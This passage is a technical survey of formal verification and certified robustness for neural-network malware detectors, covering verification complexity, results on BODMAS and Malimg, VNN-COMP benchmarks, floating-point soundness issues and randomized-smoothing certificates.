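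Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here, a solution is a counterexample, meaning a point in the box that the network gets wrong. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, and nobody has found one.

The argument for hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, each clause lists three statements, at least one of which must be true, and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that all clauses hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

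1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

This equals 0 if all three values are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. A network that adds up the results for all clauses can output the total number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could quickly decide whether some input makes the network output that number could therefore quickly solve the puzzle.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. Network inputs can be fractions, which are neither true nor false, and the construction did not rule out fractional answers that match no solution of the puzzle. The proof also did not show that a counterexample can always be written down briefly enough to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts, so the conclusion stands. For the second, they guess which ReLUs are active instead of guessing the input,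 then use linear programming to check whether a counterexample with that pattern exists.

They also proved that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so the time grows only moderately with the size of the input. A hidden layer of 4 units has at most 2⁴ = 16 patterns of active and inactive units, and a layer of 16 units has at most 65,536. A verifier can check all of these, but the maximum for 512 units is a number with 155 digits, which is far too many to check one by one.

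These are worst cases, and many patterns never occur within a given box. In the talk *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers*, Johnson (2024), one of Robinette's co-authors, describes a network with three inputs and 49 ReLUs. In principle it has 2⁴⁹ patterns (about 563 trillion), but its exact set of outputs over one input box consisted of 1,250 pieces.

Theoretical work has since extended to other security questions, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a wrong answer on any input that contains them. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proved that for triggers built from a fixed list of values, finding out whether a network has a backdoor is harder than checking robustness, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. A manageable number of robustness proofs therefore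 cannot in general replace a search for backdoors. Wurm also notes that most of these results assume networks compute with exact real numbers, while real computers round, so a proof that leaves a tiny margin might not hold for the software that runs.

### Proofs on BODMAS

Robinette and colleagues applied these methods to malware detectors in 2024. They used the BODMAS collection, in which each file is a vector of 2,381 features, and trained three very small models. One was linear, with no hidden layer, and the other two had a single hidden layer of 4 and 16 ReLUs respectively. Before training, they standardised each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. All three models were 99% accurate on the test set, which Johnson lists as 26,887 files.

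Robinette and colleagues used the same 100 randomly chosen test files for all their proofs. They set the half-width for each feature as a percentage of that feature's range. They also varied which features could change, because a small change is meaningless for many of them. They tested boxes over all 2,381 features, over the 5 they classed as continuous (such as entropy), over 34 they classed as discrete (such as counts), and over these two groups together.

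NNV handled each file in up to three steps:

1. It ran the 500 random trials described earlier, and stopped if the model got any of them wrong.
2. If all 500 were right, it ran a fast star-set calculation that accepts looser bounds to save time.
3. If that was inconclusive, it ran the slower and more precise approximate star method. If this also failed, the result was "unknown".

The random trials save time, but they can miss a small failing region. If a model misclassifies the points in 0.01% of the box, the probability that all 500 trials miss them is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

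Robinette and colleagues also ran nnenum, a verifier that starts with over-approximations and refines them until it reaches a definite answer or runs out of time. The table gives certified robust accuracy in percent. Where the verifiers' results differ, the figure for NNV comes first.

| Features that may move | Half-width, % of range | Linear model | 4 hidden units | 16 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
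| All 2,381 | 0.01 | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| All 2,381 | 0.05 | 61 | 69 / 73 | 65 / 71 |
| All 2,381 | 0.1 | 19 | 26 / 31 | 27 / 34 |
| Continuous and discrete (39) | 0.01 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Continuous and discrete (39) | 0.05 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Continuous and discrete (39) | 0.1 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Discrete (34) | 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Discrete (34) | 0.5 | 90 | 98 | 99 |
| Discrete (34) | 1 | 68 | 88 / 90 | 91 / 92 |
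| Continuous (5) | 1 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Continuous (5) | 5 | 84 | 97 | 96 |
| Continuous (5) | 10 | 56 | 81 | 82 |

The verifiers always agreed on the linear model because the bound is exact there. So when all features could move by 0.1% of their range, 81 of the 100 boxes contained a point that the linear model gets wrong. In the same test on the model with 16 hidden units, nnenum certified 34 files and NNV only 27. The model was therefore robust on at least seven files where NNV's over-approximation was too loose to prove it.

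Three models with the same accuracy thus differed in robustness, which the accuracy test could not have revealed. Robinette and colleagues concluded that larger models are more robust. The evidence is good that the two larger models are more robust than the linear one. But the models with 4 and 16 hidden units never differed by more than a few files out of 100, and at a half-width of 0.05% the smaller one did slightly better.

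The results differed most between the sets of features. At a half-width of 0.1%, the linear model's CRA was 19% when all 2,381 features could move and 96% when only the 39 continuous and discrete ones could. The formula for linear detectors explains most of this difference. If every feature had the same influence, allowing only those 39 to move would reduce the possible loss of margin by a factor of 61.

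### What the 96% covers

Robinette and colleagues showed that, for 96 of 100 files, the linear model stays correct under any change of up to 0.1% of the range in 39 of the features, provided the other 2,342 are unchanged. This CRA of 96% does not measure how often attackers fail.

With 96 successes in a sample of only 100 files, the share in the whole test set lies between about 90% and 98%, with 95% confidence. NNV could have checked all 26,887 test files in about 76 minutes, since it took an average of 0.17 seconds per file in this test on a laptop. For the linear model, the formula above takes only about 64 million multiplications for the entire test set.

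Robinette and colleagues also did not report separate results for the malicious files among the 100. If 43 of the files were malicious, in line with the collection as a whole, the CRA for malware would be between 91% (39 out of 43), if all four failures were malicious, and 100%, if all four were harmless. The range is wider for the box over all features, where the linear model's CRA for malware could be anywhere from 0%, if all 19 certified files were harmless, to 44%, if they were all malicious.

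The half-widths are also hard to interpret. Robinette and colleagues give the example of a feature with values from 3 to 567, for which 0.1% of the range is 0.56. If that feature is a count, such as the number of imported functions, no other whole number is within 0.56 of the true value. For a program that imports 200 functions, the verifier then proves that the verdict stays the same at 200.5, an impossible count, but not at 201. A half-width of 0.1% allows a count to change by one only if the range is at least 1,000.

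A half-width of 0.1% of a feature's range is a negligible change in some features and a substantial one in others. The largest range among the discrete features runs from 0 to 4.3 billion, and 0.1% of that is 4.3 million. The range depends on the most extreme files in the collection, so one unusual file can widen the box around every other file. After standardisation, the values of some discrete features span as much as 261.6 standard deviations, which makes the half-width about a quarter of a standard deviation.

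### Hashed names and file hashes

More than 2,000 of the fixed features belong to two groups that Robinette and colleagues label as hashes. For one group they give the example "Hash of original file". A file hash is a number that a fixed formula calculates from the whole file, and it changes unpredictably if even one byte changes. An attacker cannot change such a number by a small amount, so it would make sense to leave it out of the box.

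VeriVITAL's *Malware Detection*, an online tutorial from the group that develops NNV, gives this reason explicitly. It marks "hash-like" features, such as MD5 and SHA-256 file hashes, as impossible to perturb. Its sample code allows only the discrete features with a large range to change. The tutorial measures the half-width in standard deviations, while the 2024 paper uses percentages of the range, so a half-width of 0.1 in the tutorial is not comparable with 0.1% in the table above.

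But the vectors contain no file hashes. BODMAS uses the second version of the EMBER recipe, and the code for that recipe is public. Argelich, in *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification*, a 2026 project at the University of Lleida in Spain, includes a copy. The code does calculate each file's SHA-256 hash, but only to keep a record of which file it has processed. The hash never enters the vector. The 2,381 entries are as follows:

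| Part of the vector | Entries | Of which hashed names |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each byte value | 256 | 0 |
| Byte values combined with local entropy | 256 | 0 |
| Text strings | 104 | 0 |
| General information, such as file size | 10 | 0 |
| Headers | 62 | 50 |
| Sections | 255 | 250 |
| Imported libraries and functions | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Exported functions | 128 | 128 |
| Sizes and addresses of standard tables | 30 | 0 |
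| Total | 2,381 | 1,708 |

The 1,708 hashed entries are the slots for names described earlier. The software adds 1 to an imported function's slot or subtracts 1 from it. For each section, it adds or subtracts the size in one block of slots, the entropy in another and the size in memory in a third. The value ranges that Robinette and colleagues report fit this reading. One of their hash groups ranges from about −8 million to 1.6 billion, which is plausible for sums of section sizes.

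An attacker can change these entries easily. Windows ignores section names, so renaming a section that holds 16,384 bytes does not affect the program. If the old and new names belong to different slots, the software moves the 16,384 from one slot to the other, and does the same with the section's entropy and its size in memory. One new name can thus change six entries of the vector, or eight if the program starts in that section. Adding an unused import changes at least one more. These are among the simplest edits that preserve a program's function, but the box used for the 96% figure does not cover them.

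The two groups labeled as hashes contain 560 and 1,531 features, or 2,091 in total, but the recipe produces only 1,708 hashed entries. At least 383 of the features in those groups must therefore be mislabeled. They may be byte shares, which an attacker can also change.

### The case for the box

Robinette and colleagues knew that a box is a rough model of an attack. They proposed that a perturbation should have a meaning in the original file, and they called for more work on which features and changes qualify. They defended the box over all features, arguing that some of its points do correspond to meaningful changes, which makes it useful as "a high-level evaluation of the model". Johnson made a similar case in his talk. He acknowledged that points in the box may not correspond to valid programs but said that some may, and that his group was working towards perturbations that keep a program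 executable. He called specification, or stating what a verifier should prove, the major open challenge in the field.

The defence is sound in that a proof over a set covers every real file whose vector lies in that set, even if the set also contains impossible vectors. Including impossible vectors can only make the result look worse, since a model may fail on a vector that no file has. The 19% for the linear model could therefore be too pessimistic about real edits that stay within the box.

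The proof's usefulness then depends on how many real edits stay within the box. Some edits do when all features can vary. If an attacker appends 100 zero bytes to a program of one million bytes, no byte share changes by more than 0.01 percentage points, and the other features may hardly change either. But adding one import changes a slot by 1, which stays within a half-width of 0.1% only if the slot's values span at least 1,000.

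The box over 39 features has a much higher score but contains even fewer real attacks. Appending a single byte to a file changes its length, and with it the share of every byte value that the file contains. Since only 39 features can vary, at least 217 of the 256 byte shares must have stayed fixed, so no edit that makes the file longer fits in the box. Robinette and colleagues chose the 39 features because small changes to them make more sense than small changes to a yes-or-no entry. But a real edit also changes other features, and holding those features fixed excludes the edit.

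Tumlin and colleagues list malware detection among the new uses of NNV. They describe a benchmark for "realistic feature-space perturbations", with appended bytes and changes to non-executable sections as examples. Their experiments cover power grids, video and the fairness of classifiers trained on census data, among other subjects, but no malware detector. To represent appended bytes, a malware benchmark would need a set in which the file size and the share of each byte value change together, in the proportions that real padding produces. A star set can express some of these relationships, because its directions can combine several features and its inequalities can link them.

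### Yes-or-no features for byte pairs

Argelich avoids several of these problems by using simpler features. Each feature is 1 if a particular byte pair (two neighbouring bytes) occurs anywhere in the file and 0 if it does not. The benchmark's detector uses 1,000 of the 65,536 possible pairs. Its network has one hidden layer of 512 ReLUs and classified 7,388 of 7,690 BODMAS test files correctly (96.07%). That is about three percentage points below the small models on EMBER features, although the test files were different.

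An attacker who appends bytes to a file can introduce new pairs but cannot remove existing ones. To build the perturbation set, the benchmark therefore picks a number of absent pairs, lets those features change from 0 to 1, and keeps all others fixed. No half-widths are needed, because a pair is either present or absent.

The points in this set also correspond closely to real edits. An attacker who wants to add the pairs (10, 20) and (30, 40) can append the bytes 10, 20, x, 30, 40. This also creates the pairs (20, x) and (x, 30), but the detector uses only about 1.5% of all pairs, so the attacker can usually choose x so that the detector uses neither pair. Windows generally ignores bytes after the end of the last section, so the program still works.

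The verifier checks more than the real combinations of features, because it treats each free feature as a number anywhere between 0 and 1. A line in the code that would restrict it to exactly 0 or 1 is switched off. A proof still holds for every real combination, because these are all in the set. But a counterexample might give a pair the value 0.4, which no real file can have, and then it does not show that any file evades the detector. With 20 free pairs, a computer could try all 2²⁰ (about a million) real combinations, but 100 free pairs have about 10³⁰, which only a proof can cover.

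The code also picks the free pairs at random by default, whereas an attacker would pick the most useful ones. A proof for 100 randomly chosen pairs does not rule out an evasion that uses a pair outside the selection. To cover everything that appended bytes can do to this detector, the set would have to free every absent pair at once. The specification is also slightly weaker than local robustness. An output fails only if the wrong label scores at least 0.55 and the predicted label at most 0.45, so a narrow change of verdict does not count as a failure. Outputs are also compared with the network's original prediction instead of the true label, so a proof for a malicious file that the network already labels as harmless would only confirm that it keeps making the same mistake.

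## Proofs for detectors that use images of binaries

The pixels of a byteplot all have the same range, so a verifier can use the same half-width for each. Robinette and colleagues tried this simpler setting in the other half of their 2024 study. They shrank the Malimg images to 64 by 64 pixels and used 8,404 for training and 935 for testing. The networks only classify malware by family, so none of these proofs directly concerns evasion.

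### Proofs on Malimg

The simplest of their three models is linear. It scores each of the 25 families with a weighted sum of the 4,096 pixels and chooses the family with the highest score. The other two models first pass 4 or 16 small filters over the image and apply a ReLU to each filter's output at each position. If the filters are 3 by 3 pixels, a common size, each has 62 × 62 = 3,844 positions in a 64-by-64 image, so 16 filters need 61,504 ReLUs, while the largest model for feature vectors had 16 ReLUs. All three image models were 98% or 99% accurate.

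Robinette and colleagues picked 125 test images, five from each family, and allowed every pixel to change by up to one, two or three grey levels. To certify an image, a verifier had to prove that the correct family's score stays above the other 24 scores for every combination of changes within the limit. The table gives the CRA and the average time per image on a laptop for the same two verifiers.

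| Model | Grey levels | CRA, NNV | CRA, nnenum | Seconds, NNV | Seconds, nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 85% | 90% | 0.84 | 3.60 |
| Linear | 2 | 83% | 86% | 0.85 | 3.63 |
| Linear | 3 | 79% | 82% | 0.85 | 3.69 |
| 4 filters | 1 | 89% | 94% | 17.75 | 11.59 |
| 4 filters | 2 | 76% | 80% | 41.66 | 10.80 |
| 4 filters | 3 | 62% | 66% | 82.18 | 11.13 |
| 16 filters | 1 | 88% | 90% | 85.00 | 38.66 |
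| 16 filters | 2 | 82% | 86% | 210.00 | 44.16 |
| 16 filters | 3 | 67% | 64% | 710.25 | 43.43 |

NNV took 710 seconds per image, or about 25 hours for the 125 images. A wider box lets more ReLUs switch between active and inactive, and each ReLU that can switch makes NNV's calculation larger. In the same test, nnenum took 43 seconds per image but certified four fewer images.

Robinette and colleagues concluded that smaller models are preferable for this dataset because they stay robust and take less time to verify. They also noted that timeouts lowered the CRA of the larger models. The drop to 64% or 67% may therefore partly reflect the limits of the verifiers, and it does not show that the model with 16 filters is easier to fool than the linear one.

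The choice of images also affects the result. Two families, Allaple.A and Allaple.L, make up 51% of the training images but only 8% of the test cases (10 of 125). Weighting each family by its share of the training images would raise NNV's figures at two grey levels from 83%, 76% and 82% to roughly 95%, 89% and 91%.

### Families with no certified images

At two grey levels, NNV certified all five images with every model for 14 of the 25 families. It certified none from Autorun.K or Swizzor.gen!I with any model. For the related family Swizzor.gen!E, it certified two images with the linear model and none with the others. These three families account for 13 of the linear model's 21 failures and 15 of the 23 failures of the model with 16 filters.

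A shortage of training images does not explain this. The training set had 81 images of Autorun.K and 107 of Swizzor.gen!I, but only 55 of Skintrim.N, and NNV certified all five Skintrim.N images every time. Robinette and colleagues suggest sorting inputs by difficulty and reporting robustness for each level, but five images per family are too few to rank the families precisely. A model that is robust on 45% of a family's images would still fail on all five randomly chosen images about 5% of the time.

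The models may have misclassified some of these images before any change, in which case no proof was possible. Robinette and colleagues do not report accuracy by family, but they do report recall averaged over the 25 families, which was 97% for the linear model and 96% for the other two. A model that misclassified every test image from both families could have averaged at most 23/25, or 92%, so each model recognised some images from at least one of the two.

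For the model with 4 filters, nnenum certified 94% of the images at one grey level, so at most eight failed. Autorun.K and Swizzor.gen!I contributed ten images in total, so at least two of those were correctly classified and robust to a change of one level, provided nnenum's proofs were right. But a model with an average recall of 96% could still misclassify every unaltered image in one family, since 24/25 is 96%. Running each model once on the ten unaltered images would show which of them it classifies correctly.

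### Two results for the same linear model

The exact formula for linear detectors extends to 25 families. Let w be the weights for the correct family, v the weights for some other family, and m(x) the correct family's lead over that other family on the unaltered image. If each pixel can move by up to ε, then

worst lead = m(x) − ε Σ |wᵢ − vᵢ|

The model is robust on the image if the worst lead is positive for all 24 other families. Checking this takes about 98,000 multiplications per image, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

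The two verifiers always gave the same CRA for the linear model on feature vectors, but they never agreed on Malimg. At one grey level, NNV certified 106 of the 125 images and nnenum certified 112 or 113 (the published percentages are rounded). At two and three levels, the difference was three or four images. Robinette and colleagues do not explain these differences.

Timeouts are an unlikely cause, because both tools needed only a few seconds per image. Loose bounds are also unlikely, because NNV's star sets lose no precision on a linear model. Loose bounds also usually prevent more proofs as the box grows, but here the gap narrowed. The tools may have worked on slightly different problems. NNV ran from a script in MATLAB, while nnenum read the model and the box from files in standard formats, and converting between the two could have changed a weight or a limit. If only one tool cut off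 grey values below 0 or above 255, its box would have been smaller and easier to certify. Or one of the tools may have a bug. Whatever the cause, for at least six images, one tool's result did not match the exact answer to the question as Robinette and colleagues defined it. The formula would show which tool was wrong.

### The MalBeWare benchmark

Malware images have since become a standard test for verifiers. At the annual VNN-COMP competition, organisers run many verifiers on the same problems, with a time limit for each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results for MalBeWare, a benchmark of 150 problems, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. MalBeWare returned a year later. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list three networks with 50 problems each, and a total time budget averaging about 100 seconds per problem, in *The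 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Neither competition report describes where MalBeWare came from or how far its pixels may move, because the organisers had not obtained a description. It probably contains the three Malimg models or close copies of them, since the network sizes match. MalBeWare's networks have about 4,000 inputs and between 102,000 and 1.5 million adjustable numbers. The linear Malimg model has 4,096 × 25 weights and 25 constants, 102,425 in total, and the model with 16 filters would have 1,537,785 if each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels. Johnson, who worked on the Malimg proofs, is also an author of both competition reports.

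The table shows how many of the 150 problems each verifier solved, either by proving robustness or by finding a counterexample. The last column gives a typical time for a proof on what appears to be the largest network.

| Verifier | Solved, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Proofs, 2026 | Counterexamples, 2026 | Seconds per proof, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 150 | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 146 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 11 |
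| SuperSimple | – | 149 | 120 | 29 | 22 |
| Bright | – | 149 | 120 | 29 | 11 |
| Vibecheck | – | 148 | 121 | 27 | 3.3 |
| ACT | – | 148 | 120 | 28 | 0.8 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 146 | 118 | 28 | 1.6 |
| NNV | 53 | 136 | 119 | 17 | 65 |
| CORA | 97 | 126 | 116 | 10 | 0.6 |
| nnenum | 137 | 87 | 79 | 8 | no proofs |
| n2v | – | 60 | 40 | 20 | no proofs |

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it, which a graphics processor can calculate for many units at once. It adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds and splits the problem only if that fails. In 2026 it needed about a second or less for nearly all the problems with a listed time. The hardest took 35 seconds, and the only other tool to solve it was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

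Kaulen wrote SuperSimple, a basic verifier, as a baseline. It looks for a counterexample by moving the input step by step in the direction that most reduces the correct label's lead. If that fails, it calculates bounds with straight lines, as α,β-CROWN does, but never splits the problem. It still solved 149 of the 150 problems. Ladner and colleagues say that a benchmark is of limited use for measuring further progress if such a simple method can solve almost all of it.

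Computing time is no longer the main obstacle for networks of this size. The improvement since 2024 comes partly from better methods and partly from better hardware, since α,β-CROWN ran on a rented GPU server instead of a laptop. The number of problems solved also depends on the version of each program. NNV went from solving 53 problems to 136 in a year. Over the same period, nnenum fell from 137 to 87 and proved nothing on the largest network, although its 2025 version had produced 125 proofs overall.

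Every problem was solved, so any shortfall in the CRA now comes from real weaknesses rather than unfinished proofs. The 2026 results fall into three blocks of 50, apparently one per network, with 40, 39 and 42 proofs. The larger networks were therefore about as robust as the smallest one on these problems, which supports the view that timeouts caused part of the drop in the Malimg results. The comparison is loose because the images and box size may differ.

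The search for counterexamples has also improved. SuperSimple's directed search found all 29 counterexamples, whereas NNV found 17 of them in 2026 using a fixed number of samples. The 500 random trials in the Malimg study were probably as likely to miss counterexamples as NNV's sampling in 2026, so the model may not have been robust on some of the images for which NNV returned "unknown".

Larger image networks still take too long to verify in many cases. The competition includes two networks for small photographs. One is almost identical to ResNet-18, the design of the most accurate byteplot detector in Darton's comparison. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of the 200 problems on these two networks within 100 seconds each. The benchmark excludes the easiest cases, so the share solved would be higher for ordinary images.

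### Errors in the verifiers and in the arithmetic

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a proof is much harder. VNN-COMP accepts a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A correct result adds 10 points to a tool's score, and an incorrect one subtracts 150.

Some reported proofs have turned out to be false. The developers of α,β-CROWN contributed SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. All 50 problems in the 2025 edition had one, yet NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18. In the same year, NNV reported 190 proofs on 200 photograph problems, and other tools found counterexamples to 19 of those proofs. For large networks, NNV can use a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may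 explain those errors. None of the three tools received a penalty on MalBeWare in either year.

Most proofs ignore rounding, which causes another kind of error. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. A linear Malimg model adds 4,096 products for each family, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order from an ordinary processor. If two families have almost the same score, the same image can get different labels on different machines.

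Kaulen and colleagues ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples worked on one type of hardware and failed on another. They scored the whole competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench counted as correct in the exact scoring but as errors with the tolerance.

Ladner and colleagues point out that if the organisers allow a tolerance, accepting counterexamples slightly beyond the stated limits, they are testing a slightly different property. One tool could then prove the original property while another disproved the version with looser limits, and both results would count as correct.

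The 2026 rules allow a small tolerance in the output but none in the input, which must lie within the stated set. The organisers run the altered input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running neural networks. If the output violates the property without the tolerance, the counterexample is valid and overrules any reported proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the counterexample cannot be used against a proof. Suppose that an altered byteplot scores 7.31420 for the correct family and 7.31415 for another. The label is still correct, so the byteplot does not disprove robustness, but rounding on another machine might reverse such a small gap.

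This makes the scoring reproducible, but the reference program also rounds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind can settle borderline cases independently of the software that runs the network. For a detector in use, the relevant network is the one that runs, with rounding, on the customer's computer. A verifier can allow for that rounding by rounding every bound in the unfavourable direction, and the developers of PyRAT say their tool accounts for rounding on an ordinary processor. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

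The 2026 results offer only a hint about the unexplained disagreement over the linear Malimg model. On MalBeWare, nnenum received two penalties, both in the first block of 50, which appears to belong to the linear network. In both cases other tools had valid counterexamples. If nnenum was penalized for wrongly reporting proofs, the same fault in 2024 could have raised its CRA above NNV's. But the penalty also applies to a missing or faulty counterexample, and the two versions of nnenum are two years apart.

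### What three grey levels mean in a file

Even a correct proof covers only the set of inputs it specifies. For feature vectors, Robinette and colleagues tried to choose changes that correspond to meaningful changes in the file, but for images they let all 4,096 pixels change by up to the same amount. Their example attack adds faint noise to a byteplot from the Yuner.A family until a network mislabels it. They do not show that any working program would produce the resulting image.

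The shrinking of the images complicates matters further. Suppose that a program of 262,144 bytes fills a byteplot of 512 by 512 pixels, and that the software shrinks it to 64 by 64 by averaging. Each pixel of the small image is then the average of a block of 8 by 8 bytes. If an attacker changes a single unused byte from 0 to 255, that pixel rises by

255 / 64 ≈ 3.98 grey levels

The largest box in the Malimg experiments lets each pixel value change by at most three. Changing a single byte of the binary can therefore put the image outside everything the verifiers proved, even if the change has no effect on the program.

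The same edit changes a pixel more in a small file than in a large one. In the 65,536-byte example program, each pixel of the resized image averages 16 bytes, and the edit moves it by 16 levels. In a one-megabyte file drawn at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and then resized, each pixel averages 256 bytes and moves by about one level. A guarantee of three grey levels therefore corresponds to different byte changes in files of different sizes.

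The box also contains drastic changes to the file. If the software shrinks the image by averaging each block of 64 bytes, reversing the order of the bytes within every block would break almost any program but leave the small image unchanged. An attacker could also raise one byte in each of the 4,096 blocks by up to 192 without changing any pixel by more than three levels. If the software instead keeps one byte from each block and discards the other 63, the discarded bytes have no effect on the label, but the kept byte can change by only three levels. Robinette and colleagues say only that they resized the images, so it is unclear which files their proofs cover.

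Verifying the full-size byteplot would avoid the averaging but not the mismatch. A half-width of one grey level would let every byte change by one, which can corrupt both the opening "MZ" and the code. On Intel-compatible processors, the byte 116 begins an instruction that jumps if two values are equal, and 117 begins one that jumps if they differ, so a change of one level reverses the test. Most files in such a box would not work, while overwriting a single unused byte with an arbitrary value would usually produce a file outside it.

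Inserted bytes cause a bigger problem because they move everything after them. Suppose that an attacker inserts one byte ahead of a compressed section, in which byte values are close to random. Each of the eight rows in a block loses a byte at one end and gains one at the other, so 8 of the 64 values in the average are new. The standard deviation of a random byte is about 74, and the pixel typically moves by

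74 × √16 / 64 ≈ 4.6 grey levels

About half of the pixels in that section would change by more than three levels, but the proof holds only if every pixel changes by at most three.

Longer insertions can change a pixel much more. For example, part of a file might have eight rows of zeros followed by eight rows of code with an average value of 110. If the attacker inserts 512 bytes earlier in the file, everything after them moves down by one row. The pixel that covered the code now averages seven rows of code and one row of zeros, so its value drops by about 14 levels. If the attacker inserts 4,096 bytes, which adds only 1.6% to the file, zeros replace all the code in that pixel and its value drops by 110 levels.

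These calculations keep the scale of the image fixed, but a longer file produces a taller byteplot, which the software must compress more to reach 64 rows. Appending bytes can therefore shift the contents of the whole image. If the new file size crosses a threshold that changes the image's width, every row breaks at a different place, which sharply reduced accuracy in Larson and Leach's tests.

### Perturbation sets for real edits

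A better set would start from what an attacker can do to the file and then calculate how the image changes. Overwriting unused bytes is the easiest case. Suppose that the 512-by-512 byteplot contains 256 unused zeros in one row, aligned with the blocks. They cover 32 blocks, with eight bytes in each, so 32 pixels of the small image can rise by up to

8 × 255 / 64 ≈ 32 grey levels

and the other 4,064 pixels cannot change. The set is still a box, but with wide sides for a few pixels and none for the rest. Each of the 32 pixels can take values in steps of 1/64 of a level, independently of the others, and every such combination belongs to a real file. A proof over this box would cover everything the attacker can write into those 256 bytes. Existing verifiers accept boxes of this shape, although wider sides make the bounds looser and the proof harder.

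Verifying insertions requires many boxes, because each combination of position and length shifts the image differently. If a program has five places where an attacker can insert up to 4,096 bytes in steps of 512, there are 40 ways to make one insertion. A verifier that takes one second per box could check them all in less than a minute. But an attacker can also use several places at once. With nine choices at each place, including no insertion, there are 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations, which would take more than 16 hours to check. VNN-COMP's problem format already allows a property to cover several boxes.

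Verification should also cover the step that turns bytes into the small image. Averaging is a weighted sum, so a developer can add it to the front of the network as an extra layer and state the perturbation set directly in bytes. The example would then have 262,144 inputs instead of 4,096. That is large but not infeasible. VNN-COMP includes a network for photographs with 150,528 inputs, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for that network.

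This approach could follow examples from other fields. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for handwritten digits in which a second network slants the digit before the classifier receives it. The verifier varies the slant, so the pixels change together. Another benchmark calculates how each pixel of an indoor scene can change when a camera moves slightly. For a third, developers wrote variants of a sentence with the same meaning, converted them to numbers and verified the network over the smallest box that contains them all. The same method could work for malware, using edited versions of a program that still run. The box would include many vectors that belong to no program, and it might not include edits that the developers had not tried.

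A set for malware would also need a reliable list of the bytes that an attacker can change without breaking the program. Some programs check their own contents or read data from places that Windows ignores, so developers would have to run altered copies to confirm that they still work. They would also have to train the network on harmless files for the proof to address evasion.

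## Statistical certificates from randomly altered copies

A raw-byte detector has no resizing step, so a guarantee can refer directly to the bytes of the file. But its input is much longer than a shrunken byteplot, and inserted bytes still shift everything after them. Some researchers therefore run the network on many altered copies of a file, without analysing its internals, and derive a guarantee from how often the network gives each label.

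### Why verifiers struggle with MalConv

MalConv, the early raw-byte detector, turns each byte into 8 learned numbers, so a two-million-byte file becomes 16 million numbers, compared with 150,528 inputs for the largest VNN-COMP network mentioned above. It then applies 128 filters to each of 4,000 windows of 500 bytes, producing 512,000 outputs. Each output is a filter's response multiplied by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. The triangle that encloses a ReLU does not enclose this product, so a verifier would need other bounds, which may be looser.

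Verification is difficult partly because of size, but also because a useful guarantee must cover edits at unknown positions as well as insertions, which can change nearly every window. If an attacker could overwrite only 100 bytes at known positions in a single window, the outputs for the other 3,999 windows would stay the same, and a verifier would have to bound just 128 outputs.

There are too many possible files to try them all. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) calculated in *RS-Del* that more than 255¹²⁸ files, or about 10³⁰⁸, lie within 128 single-byte edits of any given file. Their method needs a few thousand runs of the network.

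### Voting on altered copies

The method is a form of randomized smoothing. A program makes many randomly altered copies of a file, the network labels each copy, and the smoothed detector gives the file the most common label. Let μ be the probability that the network labels a randomly altered copy malicious. With two labels and a simple majority vote, the smoothed detector flags the file if μ is at least ½.

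A small edit to the file changes only some of the copies, so it can change μ only slightly. The maximum change depends on how the program makes the copies, not on the network, so the network can have any size or design. The network must still work on altered files, so developers train it on altered copies too.

Huang and colleagues make each copy by deleting each byte of the file with probability p, independently of the others. At p = 0.995, a file of one million bytes shrinks to about 5,000 bytes, still in their original order.

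### The deletion certificate

Suppose that an attacker overwrites r bytes of a file. Make one copy of the original and one copy of the edited version with the same random choices, so that both lose the bytes at the same positions. All r edited bytes disappear with probability pʳ. In that case the two copies are identical, and the network must give them the same label. The labels can differ only in the remaining cases, so the edit changes the share of malicious votes by at most

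1 − pʳ

The verdict "malicious" therefore survives if μ − (1 − pʳ) is at least ½. Solving for r gives

r ≤ ln(3/2 − μ) / ln p

The same argument shows that random deletion alone also protects against insertions, because a copy that has lost every inserted byte could also have come from the original file. It protects against deletions too, since the program may delete the same bytes from the original as the attacker did. For a mixture of edits, Huang and colleagues compare the original and edited files through their longest common subsequence, the longest series of bytes that appears in both in the same order. They prove that overwriting is the worst case, and their theorem gives the formula above when both labels need half the votes.

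The largest possible μ is 1, when the network labels every copy malicious. At p = 0.995 the limit is then

ln(½) / ln(0.995) ≈ 138.3

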